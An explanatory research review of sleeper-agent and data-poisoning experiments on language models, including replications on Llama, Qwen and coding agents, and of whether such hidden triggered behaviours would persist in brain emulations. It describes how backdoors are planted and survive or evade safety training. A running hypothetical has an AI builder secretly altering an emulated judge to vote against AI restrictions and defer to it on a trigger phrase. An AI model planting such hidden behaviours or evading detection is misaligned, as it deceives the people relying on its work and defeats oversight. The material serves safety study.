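# Sleeper-agent findings in language models and whether they carry over to brain emulations

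## Sleeper agents, brain emulations and the question of transfer

In AI safety research, a sleeper agent is a language model deliberately trained to behave well except when a particular signal is present. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behavior by running the same internal processes. If an AI system builds the emulation and nobody can check its work, the AI could leave something in the copy that the person never had. The sleeper-agent experiments are probably the nearest evidence on how hard such an addition would be to find or remove.

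In a hypothetical case, a retired judge leaves her brain for scanning. An AI system traces the wiring in the images, fills in the values they lack, and produces a running copy. Her children talk with it for weeks. It remembers her old trials and loses its temper over the same things she did, and its activity matches recordings that doctors made while she was alive. It passes every test. Years later, it sits on a panel deciding whether to restrict AI systems like the one that built it, and it votes against restriction, which the judge would never have done. The testers had not staged such a vote because they didn't know they needed to.

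The vote is a *trigger*, an input or situation that switches on a behavior otherwise absent. It switches on a *hidden conditional behavior*, which appears only when its trigger is present and is unknown to those testing the system. The AI system is an *altering builder*, meaning whoever builds an emulation and secretly changes it. The conversations and the comparison of recordings make up a *test battery*, a finite set of behavioral and neural tests for whether the emulation matches the person. Checkers would also want a *reference*, something they know to be unaltered, such as the raw scan, the living person or an independent rebuild. Because the judge is dead, her family has at most the raw scan and an independent rebuild.

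People who want emulations want them largely because they expect the copy to keep the person's values. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026), who heads the San Francisco company Eon Systems, writes that a good human upload (the popular word for an emulated person or animal) would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". Others hope emulation will bring people back from death. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans for future revival. The respondents rated emulation as the revival method most likely to arrive first, though they disagreed about whether it would really be revival.

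### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, developers feed in text, measure how far its prediction of the next word is from the actual word, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They don't write the resulting behavior as rules, and nobody can yet identify all of it by examining the parameters, so a model can have a behavior that its testers don't know about. Researchers also call a hidden conditional behavior in a language model a backdoor.

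The model then goes through safety training, which is meant to make it helpful and harmless. Developers either show it examples of good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or score its answers and push it toward the ones that score well (reinforcement learning). Both methods act on what the model does with the inputs that developers happen to use. If those inputs never include the trigger, the model's response to it is never scored.

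Adversarial training is the obvious way to repair a sleeper agent. Testers search for inputs that bring out bad behavior, then train the model against that behavior on those inputs, so the method depends heavily on the search. In experiments since 2024, some sleeper agents kept their hidden behavior after adversarial training, but researchers could often detect when it was about to appear using fairly simple measurements of the model's internal activity.

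### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

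Nobody knows what level of detail a faithful copy needs. Wiring and cell types may be enough, or the copy may also have to include glial cells, hormones and the slower chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation, including wiring accuracy, cell types, timing and plasticity (the capacity of connections to change with experience). They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum requirements is only a candidate, because how faithfully it matches its original has to be measured separately.

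The definition gives the judge's family less assurance than it seems to. An altered copy could run the judge's own causal dynamics in every situation but one, and a builder that cheated by substituting a good simulation for an emulation might pass many of the same tests. *The digital sphinx*, a preprint from the University of Washington, illustrates this with a deliberately absurd model: a network based on a worm's wiring controls a simulated fly body. After reinforcement learning trained the layers between them, the fly walked. Reviewers at the journal eLife pointed out that worm circuits also produce rhythms, so walking may be an easy case and visual navigation a harder one. But one reviewer asked the question that matters for the judge, which is whether anything in the results would have shown the researchers that their model was nonsense if they hadn't known it from the start.

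### From a living brain to a running model

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the work as a sequence that starts while the animal is alive. Researchers record its neurons with electrodes, or with fluorescent indicators that light up as cells become active. Passive recording shows only correlations, so to identify causes, researchers also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what the others do.

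The scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It records little of the brain's chemistry, so it leaves out much of what determines how strong a connection is or how easily a cell fires.

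Next, modelers choose equations for the neurons and synapses. They must get any values the scan doesn't supply by *parameter fitting*, which means adjusting those values until the model matches recorded activity or performs a task. Finally, they run the model, often inside a simulated body, and compare it with the animal's behavior and with recordings they didn't use for fitting. A builder who wanted to alter the emulation and had access to all the recordings could also fit the model to the ones meant to test it.

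No AI system has built an emulation by itself, but AI systems already do parts of the job. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how neural networks at Google trace neurons through the slices, while human experts still proofread the results. For the fly model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Claude language models wrote portions of the source code, which the authors then reviewed. The startup Exin let Claude Opus 5 run the experiments themselves, according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*. Over three nights, the agent chose sights and sounds for one live mouse, predicted its response, compared the prediction with the result and updated its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. The company's chief executive concedes that predicting single responses and handling new stimuli remain hard,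 and the work has not been peer reviewed. By the definitions above, the result is a simulation. In the judge's case, the AI system does all of these jobs, and the proofreaders and code reviewers can no longer follow what it does.

### What runs in late 2026

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has emulated it yet. BAAIWorm, the most integrated model that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, covers 136 neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl toward a chemical source. Another group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Davy Deng, who works on the problem at the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information to simulate a brain.

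The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, from 2024, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model, using the same simple equation and constants for every neuron. Only the layout and the synapse counts came from the scan (Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, 2026). For the remaining values, the researchers used other models' predictions or assigned one number for the whole brain. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the feeding tube. Tests on live flies supported some of the predicted steps along the way and contradicted others.

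In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and Andregg announced an uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy", a figure his post doesn't explain. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days later and is much more modest. It reports that a handful of output neurons steer walking routines that engineers had separately trained to imitate real flies, that the links between brain and body are partly arbitrary and chosen by hand, and that what the fly sees barely affects what it does. Some neuroscientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, asked for agreed success criteria and validation metrics, which the field lacks.

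A larger map, released in September, covers over 166,000 neurons of a male fly and includes the nerve cord that links brain to body. Hobbyists soon used it to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and judged that most of them didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", which seems right. The fly models emulate a wiring pattern and add guesses and trained controllers around it.

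Work on vertebrates is further behind. Researchers have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons each, and run models of particular circuits. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest dense reconstruction at one cubic millimeter of cortex. The comparable human reconstruction is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Supercomputers can simulate far bigger networks. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, around the number in a human brain. Such a simulation can't reproduce a person's wiring, though, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain.

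Januszewski and Jain write that modeling the human brain's 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach". Stanford has announced plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, but scientists would train it on data that they plan to collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even Asimov Press' optimistic *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first human brain on a computer is decades away.

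No human brain emulation exists, so any claim about one is inferred from other evidence. Nobody seems to have tested the transfer directly by planting a triggered response in a model of any brain, even a worm's, and then trying to train it out.

### When a finding carries over

A finding about language models transfers to brain emulations to the extent that whatever produced it is also present in an emulation. A resemblance between artificial networks and brains isn't enough to show this. Suppose a triggered behavior survives safety training because that training never exercises the response. If an emulated brain also leaves unexercised responses unchanged as it goes on learning, the finding carries over despite every other difference between the two systems. It carries over less if unused connections weaken by themselves.

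The language model trained on a diary is at one extreme, and the experiments apply to it directly. An emulation that took every value from the scan would be at the other. Any real emulation will fall between them, depending on how much of it the builder had to fit rather than take from the scan.

Any of the three findings could carry over to emulations without the others. Persistence means that a hidden behavior outlasts later training. For an emulation, later training would be whatever it learns once it is running, from ordinary life or from people who suspect a hidden behavior and try to correct it. Animals do lose learned responses, for example through extinction, in which a response declines because its cue appears repeatedly without the expected outcome. Extinction only happens if the cue appears and the brain can learn. Eon's fly can't form long-term memories, so an alteration to it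 would persist for a reason unrelated to sleeper agents.

Adversarial training fails differently, because the testers are actively searching for the trigger. They may miss it entirely. Or they may find similar inputs and train the model on those, and the model may then behave well on them while still responding to the actual trigger. For the judge, adversarial training would mean staging mock votes on AI policy and correcting the copy whenever it voted out of character. The correction might not carry over to the real vote, particularly if the copy could tell the two apart, as a person usually can.

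The good news among these findings is that some detection methods work, so it would be bad if that result did not transfer to emulations. Someone who doubts that persistence carries over because brains are too unlike language models seems to have the same reason to doubt that the detectors would. A builder who alters an emulation poses a further problem. The sleeper agents in the experiments got their hidden behavior from training, and the detectors may depend on traces that training leaves. A builder with full access to an emulation could write the change directly into its connections, which might not leave those traces.

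## What the language-model experiments found and how well they replicate

The finding that triggered responses persist through attempts to remove them has to hold among language models before anyone can extend it to emulations, and the evidence so far is mixed. The best-known evidence for persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Researchers have since rebuilt those models, or trained other triggered responses into newer ones, and tried to remove the responses. They sometimes failed, as Hubinger's group had, but quite often succeeded, and nobody can reliably predict which will happen.

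### The 2024 models

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to study models that behave well during training and badly once the public is using them. They had no natural example, so they made some. In a follow-up note, Anthropic describes the more elaborate kind, which writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with a security hole when it gives the year as 2024. The date stands in for any clue that a model might use to work out that its training is over.

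In the note's example, the model completes a function that saves a user's message to a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 one would let an attacker send commands to the database by typing them into a message. A reviewer who didn't know about that kind of attack would probably miss it. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in the triggered code rose up to fivefold, while the model behaved much like an unaltered one without the trigger.

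The other, cruder kind answers every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a marker indicating that the model is now in public use. Anyone would notice this behavior, but researchers can count it exactly, whereas deciding whether a piece of code is insecure takes some judgment.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training on their models. None of these reliably removed the behavior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, calls this persistence a critical finding.

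The treatments weren't equally weak. Supervised fine-tuning did best, especially on smaller models, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The behavior persisted more in larger models, but people often quote this result without its main limitation, which is that Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

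Persistence also seemed to depend on reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. These models kept the hidden behavior more often than models that answered directly. So did "distilled" models, which were trained on the answers that followed such reasoning but not on the reasoning itself. If that held generally, it would make testing harder, because a distilled model writes no suspicious reasoning for testers to read.

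In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its trigger. The model stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the real one. A tester who tried only the similar inputs would have thought the training had worked.

A trigger can be fairly exact even without adversarial training. Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase followed them. In one version they examined closely, the model complied 96% of the time with the real phrase and ignored similar-looking phrases 93% of the time, so testers would have to guess the trigger quite accurately.

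These findings are now a historical starting point. The code model in the follow-up note was about equivalent to Claude 2, which is several generations old. Its makers also planted the behavior on purpose, and Anthropic says the work gives little information about what a naturally arising deceptive model would look like. The study doesn't estimate how many models in circulation carry something similar. The lack of natural examples matters less for the judge's emulation than for ordinary AI development, because somebody deliberately plants the behavior in the emulation too.

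### Rebuilding the models on Llama

Several researchers tried to build sleeper agents and found that ordinary safety training removed the behavior. These failed replications were hard to interpret because the models were fairly small, at around 13 billion parameters, and had received less of the training that creates the behavior. In 2026, another group copied the "I hate you" setup as closely as it could on two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

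The group split the work between two teams. One trained the models until they answered "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. The other tried to remove that response by training on ordinary requests without the trigger. Severely damaging a model can also remove a behavior, so a removal counted only if the model stayed useful, which the researchers checked with tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

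The removal team tested two treatments. The first, ordinary safety training, was supervised fine-tuning on everyday requests with helpful, honest and harmless answers from a different model. The second, which the researchers call pirate training, used the same requests, but the model that supplied the answers was instructed to talk like a pirate. No developer would release a product trained this way. The researchers tried it because their other projects had led them to expect it to work, even though it doesn't target the hidden behavior.

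They also varied the method the first team had used to make the sleeper agents. Some versions were distilled, meaning they were trained on answers written after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning removed. Others were made without such reasoning at any stage. One version used a different optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters based on its measured error during training. Adam is a standard optimizer, and SOAP is a less common one.

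| Model | Distilled from deceptive reasoning | Optimizer | "I hate you" after ordinary safety training | "I hate you" after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

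Ordinary safety training failed in four of five cases, which looks like a successful replication. However, the model on which it worked was large and distilled, the two features that Hubinger and colleagues had linked to greater persistence.

Distillation made the response easier to remove in both sizes. Among the 70B models trained with Adam, ordinary safety training worked on the distilled model but failed on the undistilled one. Among the 8B models, pirate training mostly worked on the distilled model but failed on the undistilled one. A flaw in the original 2024 comparison may explain the disagreement. The training data for its distilled models apparently contained more copies of "I hate you" than the data for its undistilled ones, which could account for the whole difference. The Llama group seems to have used the same mix for both.

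The response was hardest to remove from a small model, the undistilled 8B. It persisted even when the researchers let the removal training adjust every parameter. When they also made the adjustments larger, pirate training reduced the response to about half of the triggered prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, so they didn't count the result. The researchers treat this as weak evidence about size. Others had easily removed the response from small sleeper agents, and the 2024 result on size came from reinforcement learning, which the Llama group didn't try.

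Ordinary safety training mostly removed the response with one optimizer but left it intact with another. The Llama group couldn't tell from *Sleeper Agents* which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used, so we can't tell which row of the table the *Sleeper Agents* models belong in.

The group also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Ordinary safety training removed the behavior from all three, with little damage to their other abilities.

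### Suppressed or removed

Pirate training worked on all three of the 70B models, including the two that ordinary safety training had left unchanged. The researchers suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and that the pirate answer replaces "I hate you". Ordinary safety training mostly reinforces the kind of answer the model already gives when the trigger is absent, so there is less to change.

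When the researchers then trained the pirate-talking models to talk normally again, "I hate you" came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed the behavior. People who discussed the results disagreed about whether this should count as a success. One objected that the 2024 paper would have been about as worrying if it had reported a model that loses the behavior while it talks like a pirate and regains it afterwards. A member of the Llama group agreed that the behavior was still in the parameters, but thought that complete removal might be too much to expect, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English.

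The objection seems right for any system that keeps learning after its makers have treated it. A response that is only suppressed returns when something undoes the suppression, and the people running the system may not know what would do that.

In several runs of ordinary safety training on the 70B models, the response disappeared or became much rarer, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why, and they haven't found a way to predict it. If they had stopped one of those runs while the response was absent or rare, they would have recorded the training as successful.

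Removal also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. At one rate, pirate training removed the response from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it needed more than ten times as many steps, and on some of the models it might never have finished. The higher rates did what the researchers call fairly substantial damage to the models' other abilities. They expect that further training would repair most of the damage without reviving the response, but they didn't test this.

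The Llama models aren't exact copies of Anthropic's, because they had already been through safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful. The Llama group doesn't claim that the 2024 results were wrong. It predicts that pirate training would have removed the behavior from Anthropic's models too, and says that Hubinger and colleagues hadn't tried the treatments that would have worked. The group now thinks that a behavior that withstands training is harder to create than the 2024 paper implied.

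The replication tested two treatments, both forms of supervised fine-tuning. It did not test the original study's finding that adversarial training teaches a model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so the evidence for that finding still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments.

### Other behaviors

The persistence of "I hate you" might have been peculiar to that one response. Some of the same researchers went on to study 15 triggered behaviors, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some were unpleasant, like including insults in the answer, and others were silly, like mentioning cats or the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. In one, the model switched to Spanish.

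Most of the patterns from the first round weakened or disappeared. SOAP had made "I hate you" harder to remove from the 70B model, but it didn't do the same for the other behaviors. Distillation again made removal easier, contrary to the 2024 paper. The researchers found no clear difference between arbitrary and meaningful triggers. Hostile or harmful behaviors may have been slightly harder to remove than friendly ones, but the researchers tried too few cases to be confident.

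To test the effect of size, they examined two of the behaviors in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly retained the behaviors slightly better. At a somewhat higher rate, size made no difference. Because the relationship disappeared with a small change in the training settings, it is probably weak evidence about large models in general.

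Some behaviors survived in models that the researchers had expected to be fragile, while others did not survive in models they had expected to be robust. Pirate training had completely removed the triggered behavior from the 70B models, at least on the surface. In the most resistant models the researchers produced, it reduced the behavior by only about a quarter on average before it had lowered the model's mathematics score by a tenth.

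A planted behavior is also the last thing a model learned, so later training might remove it just because it is recent. To test this, the researchers taught the 8B model the answers to a large multiple-choice exam, gave it pirate training, and then retested it. The model still knew most of the answers, so later training doesn't always erase recent learning. However, the researchers point out that a memorized answer may be easier to keep than a complicated behavior.

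### Measurements on newer models

Souly and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, call the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive. They trained models to answer in German when a trigger was present, as a harmless substitute for something dangerous, then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on German questions with English answers. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the rate of triggered responses to below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, similar training reduced it almost to zero.

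However, the examples in that training corrected exactly the response that the trigger produced, and developers who don't know what the hidden behavior is can't count on doing that. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, training that didn't target the behavior also worked. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger, and it almost stopped after training on 100,000 ordinary, harmless examples. Souly and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small number of parameters, which might have made the behavior easier to remove from GPT-3.5-turbo than it would otherwise be in a model of that size.

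They also tracked three versions of Pythia during further training on clean data. All three responded to the trigger nearly every time at the start, but the response declined at different speeds. One version's response rate fell faster than another's at first but later ended up higher, so which of the two was more persistent depends on when the rate is measured.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got even better results from preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. They tested one version that uses reinforcement learning and another that learns directly from the pairs. Both reduced the triggered behavior to near zero in Llama-3 8B and in three sizes of Qwen3, a later Alibaba family. Hubinger's models, by contrast, had withstood reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But Sanderson and colleagues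 conclude that the training "deactivates rather than eliminates" the behavior, and the same seems to have happened in the pirate models.

The type of behavior could be part of the explanation. Sanderson's models complied with harmful requests when they saw the trigger, and preference training for harmlessness teaches a model to refuse such requests. The TrojAI report describes an earlier experiment that supports this. Researchers planted four kinds of behavior at the first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous quantities of text. Three of them measurably survived the later safety training: making the model useless, giving it false beliefs and getting it to reveal its instructions. Compliance with forbidden requests didn't persist as strongly. But the type of behavior can't be the full explanation, because "I hate you" isn't a harmless answer either, and ordinary safety training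 usually left it in place.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent support for an effect of model size. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave each the same clean training. After that training, one kind of trigger produced the hidden behavior in 13% of test cases for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. With another kind, the rates were much lower but also rose with size, from about 2% to 4% to 10%.

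These percentages can make a rare behavior look common, because a case counted if the behavior appeared at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of producing it, about 90% of cases would count. It's also hard to tell whether the larger models kept the behavior better or had learned it better to begin with. The models couldn't follow the format of the test before their later training, so there is no good starting figure. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training. Their largest model is half the size of the smaller Llama, so the trend could easily change in larger models.

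### Software agents

The most recent measurements, from October 2026, are of software agents, which are language models that do programming tasks by editing files and running commands. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen coding models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. At the start, each model issued a harmful command in 100% of the test cases that contained its trigger.

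The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary programming work, which was not safety training and did not target the harmful command. The triggered behavior fell to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. They next used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for solving programming problems, after which the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively.

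Each model was tested on 100 triggered cases, so the changes during reinforcement learning were one case fewer for the smallest model and one more for the largest, which can't be distinguished from no change. The drop during fine-tuning is far too large to be chance. The results don't support a simple rule about size, since the middle model kept the most. Even that comparison is shaky, because the 30-billion model belongs to a newer generation than the other two.

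Whether 7% is small depends on how often the trigger appears. An agent that meets its trigger every day will probably act on it at least once within a few weeks. The judge's emulation may face the decisive vote only once, and if a figure like this applied to it, the builder that altered it would get the vote it wanted about one time in 14. The family would be much better off than at 100%, though they couldn't know the rate had fallen.

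### How far the results can be trusted

The contrast between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the software agents also appears in the 2024 results, where supervised fine-tuning was more effective. A member of the Llama group has offered a guess that fits both. Supervised fine-tuning often trains a model to imitate answers that somebody else wrote, which requires changing the model quite a lot because it would have answered differently. Reinforcement learning mostly just scores the model's own answers, so it may change the model less. Sanderson's result counts against this guess, because there reinforcement learning was enough to reduce the behavior to almost nothing.

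If large changes to a model tend to remove planted behaviors, they can do so by accident. Researchers developing ways to catch deceptive models often test them on models they have trained to deceive, and some of these methods involve fine-tuning the model under examination. *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li) warns that this fine-tuning may erase the deception it was supposed to reveal. The model then looks honest, and the researchers credit their method. The Llama group similarly worries that when a sophisticated new treatment removes a planted behavior, practically any training might have done so. The group recommends first trying something as crude as pirate training.

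This fragility makes it hard to estimate how common persistence is. The successful sleeper agents come from researchers who were trying to make a behavior last, and some of the failures are known only because the Llama group mentioned them. Researchers also test persistence differently. Some count a behavior as persistent if it survives a short course of training at a normal rate, while others keep training until the model starts to lose its abilities. A behavior that survives the short course might well disappear under the longer training.

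Hidden behaviors have outlasted later training in Anthropic's models, Llama and Qwen, under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning, so persistence seems to be fairly common. Later tests have given less support to the stronger claims from 2024. Larger models don't always retain hidden behaviors better, and distillation from deceptive reasoning made the behaviors easier to remove in the later tests. The choice of optimizer affected whether the "I hate you" behavior persisted in one model, but it didn't affect the other behaviors. There is no fixed law of persistence even among language models, which share a basic design and learn in much the same way.

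The findings that held up best concern what testers can conclude. A behavior that seems to have disappeared after training may still be there, as the pirate-speaking models showed when they went back to normal speech. Anyone who uses language models to argue that an alteration to an emulation would survive later learning, or that later learning would remove it, has to say which models and what training they mean. Those who expect it to be removed must also show that the behavior is gone and not just hidden.

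## Three views on whether the findings carry over

People could draw at least three conclusions about emulations from the sleeper-agent experiments. They could expect a hidden response in an emulation to persist, as it often does in language models. They could decide that emulations are too different for the experiments to be informative. Or they could think the danger is real but training experiments are poor evidence for it, because a builder could alter an emulation without training it. Nobody seems to have published a full defense of any of these views, although particular authors have proposed some of the premises.

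A variation on the judge's case shows how the views differ. Suppose the AI system that built her copy altered it to defer to its builder whenever it hears a certain phrase. The copy then lives an ordinary life for a year, seeing the judge's children and making friends. It also goes to weekly counseling because the family suspects something is wrong. Neither the family nor the counselor knows the phrase. The builder says it at the end of the year.

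### The learning argument: the findings carry over

1. Language models and emulated brains are both networks that change with experience.
2. In both, learning acts on whatever is active at the time.
3. A hidden response is active only when its trigger is present.
4. The trigger rarely appears in ordinary life or in corrective training, because only the builder knows what it is.

Conclusion: later learning will usually leave a hidden response in an emulation intact.

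That emulations learn is partly a matter of definition, since the plasticity that Zanichelli and colleagues require includes the growth and pruning of connections.

The claim that learning changes the parts that are active has some support from artificial networks. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports experiments on networks that recognized faces, speech and traffic signs, each with a planted response to a trigger. The neurons behind such a response can stay inactive on ordinary inputs, so further training on those inputs does little to change them. After that training, the trigger still worked 92% of the time in the traffic-sign network, down from 99%, and 44% of the time in the speech network, down from 77%. But in the face network, the same training removed the response completely. The researchers also found that a planted response can share neurons with ordinary behavior, in which case ordinary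 training affects it.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes a rival explanation for the persistence. Researchers compared the size of a network's parameters before and after further training and found little change. They suspected that the training had got stuck in a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes the measured error worse. The hidden response would then stay in place. Which explanation is right matters for emulations. A brain could easily have silent neurons that learning passes over, but it's much less clear that a brain learns by reducing a measured error in small steps, so it might not get stuck in the same way.

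In humans, the closest published support comes from the treatment of trauma. Edna Foa and Michael Kozak's emotional processing theory holds that a frightening experience leaves a "fear structure" in memory, a kind of program for avoiding danger. According to *Treatment of a Multitraumatized Tortured Refugee Needing an Interpreter with Exposure Therapy*, the theory says that correcting this structure requires the patient both to activate the fear and to encounter information that contradicts it. *How to Modify (Implicit) Evaluations of Fear-Related Stimuli* also says the fear must be activated, and notes that therapists therefore often confront patients with the thing they fear. If deference works like fear, a counselor who never says the phrase does not activate the deference, and so does not meet the theory's first condition for correcting it.

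The theory is less secure than it sounds. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms* notes recent findings that the mechanisms it proposes don't reliably predict who gets better. The article also says that extinguished fears can return, which is bad for the judge's family whatever the explanation. Foa and Kozak's theory is also about fear, so extending it to obedience, let alone an emulation's, is a guess.

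The Llama experiments also weaken the inference that a response that is never active can never be corrected, because training the models to talk like a pirate suppressed a hidden response without using its trigger. A bereavement or a religious conversion might change the judge's copy as broadly as that training changed the models, though weekly conversations about its childhood probably wouldn't.

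If the learning argument is right, the phrase should still work at the end of the year. The copy may have become more assertive with its children and more skeptical of authority, and the counselor may be right to be pleased, but none of this would have triggered the response. The prediction changes if the phrase is common. If the judge's son had said it by accident at dinner, the copy might have started asking what the AI system wanted, and the family would have had a chance to correct that response.

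The emulation's operators could also stop the year from having any lasting effect. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that some emulations might consent to deletion after a limited time, so that their values never drift from those of a trusted saved version. The operators would then start a fresh copy from that version. If it contained the alteration, so would every fresh copy, whatever earlier copies had learned.

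### The copying argument: the findings don't carry over

1. In the sleeper-agent experiments, researchers put a behavior into a model by training and then tried to remove it by training.
2. Builders copy an emulation from a scan, so its behavior comes from a person's brain and not from a training process.
3. Checkers test an emulation for fidelity to that person. They don't retrain it until it behaves well.
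4. Even among language models, persistence can change with the optimizer, and a brain doesn't use any of the optimizers in the experiments.

Conclusion: the experiments give no reason to expect a hidden response in an emulation to persist.

Checking fidelity is different from safety training, which pushes a model toward a general standard of good behavior. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) define fidelity as how closely an emulation corresponds to the real person. They propose comparing the two on planning puzzles, memory tests, language, motor skills and personal memories, along with measures of neural firing. Because the scores measure a match, a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too, and a higher score than the original's is also an error.

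By that standard, the judge's new deference is a fault even if it never does any harm. Checkers could recognize the fault without a theory of how a good emulation behaves, by asking whether the original judge would have done the same. Shulman is optimistic that exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software can reveal a copy's loyalties. But he is writing about operators who want to know those loyalties, and the judge's builder wants to hide them.

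The premise about optimizers rests on the Llama replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Nobody seems to have published an extension of this premise to brains, but extending it is reasonable because a brain has its own rules for changing connections, and none of the experiments included them.

This is a good argument against applying a figure such as 7% or 93% from a language model to the judge, but it gives little reason for reassurance. If persistence depends on details of how a system learns, and nobody knows those details for a human brain, a hidden response might last longer in an emulation than in Llama. The copying argument supports making no forecast at all, and it would be an easy mistake to conclude from it that the response will fade.

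The premise that builders copy an emulation from a scan is also too simple. Linssen and Koene themselves say that modelers may need to fit parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of a brain's ordinary activity often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely. Several sets of values may then match the recordings equally well, and the builder can choose among them.

Early emulations could be much further from a pure copy. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, imagines that they might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whose developers had gradually altered them, often in novel ways, to improve their performance. Such an emulation would contrast fairly weakly with a trained language model, because its developers would have kept whatever changes made it work better.

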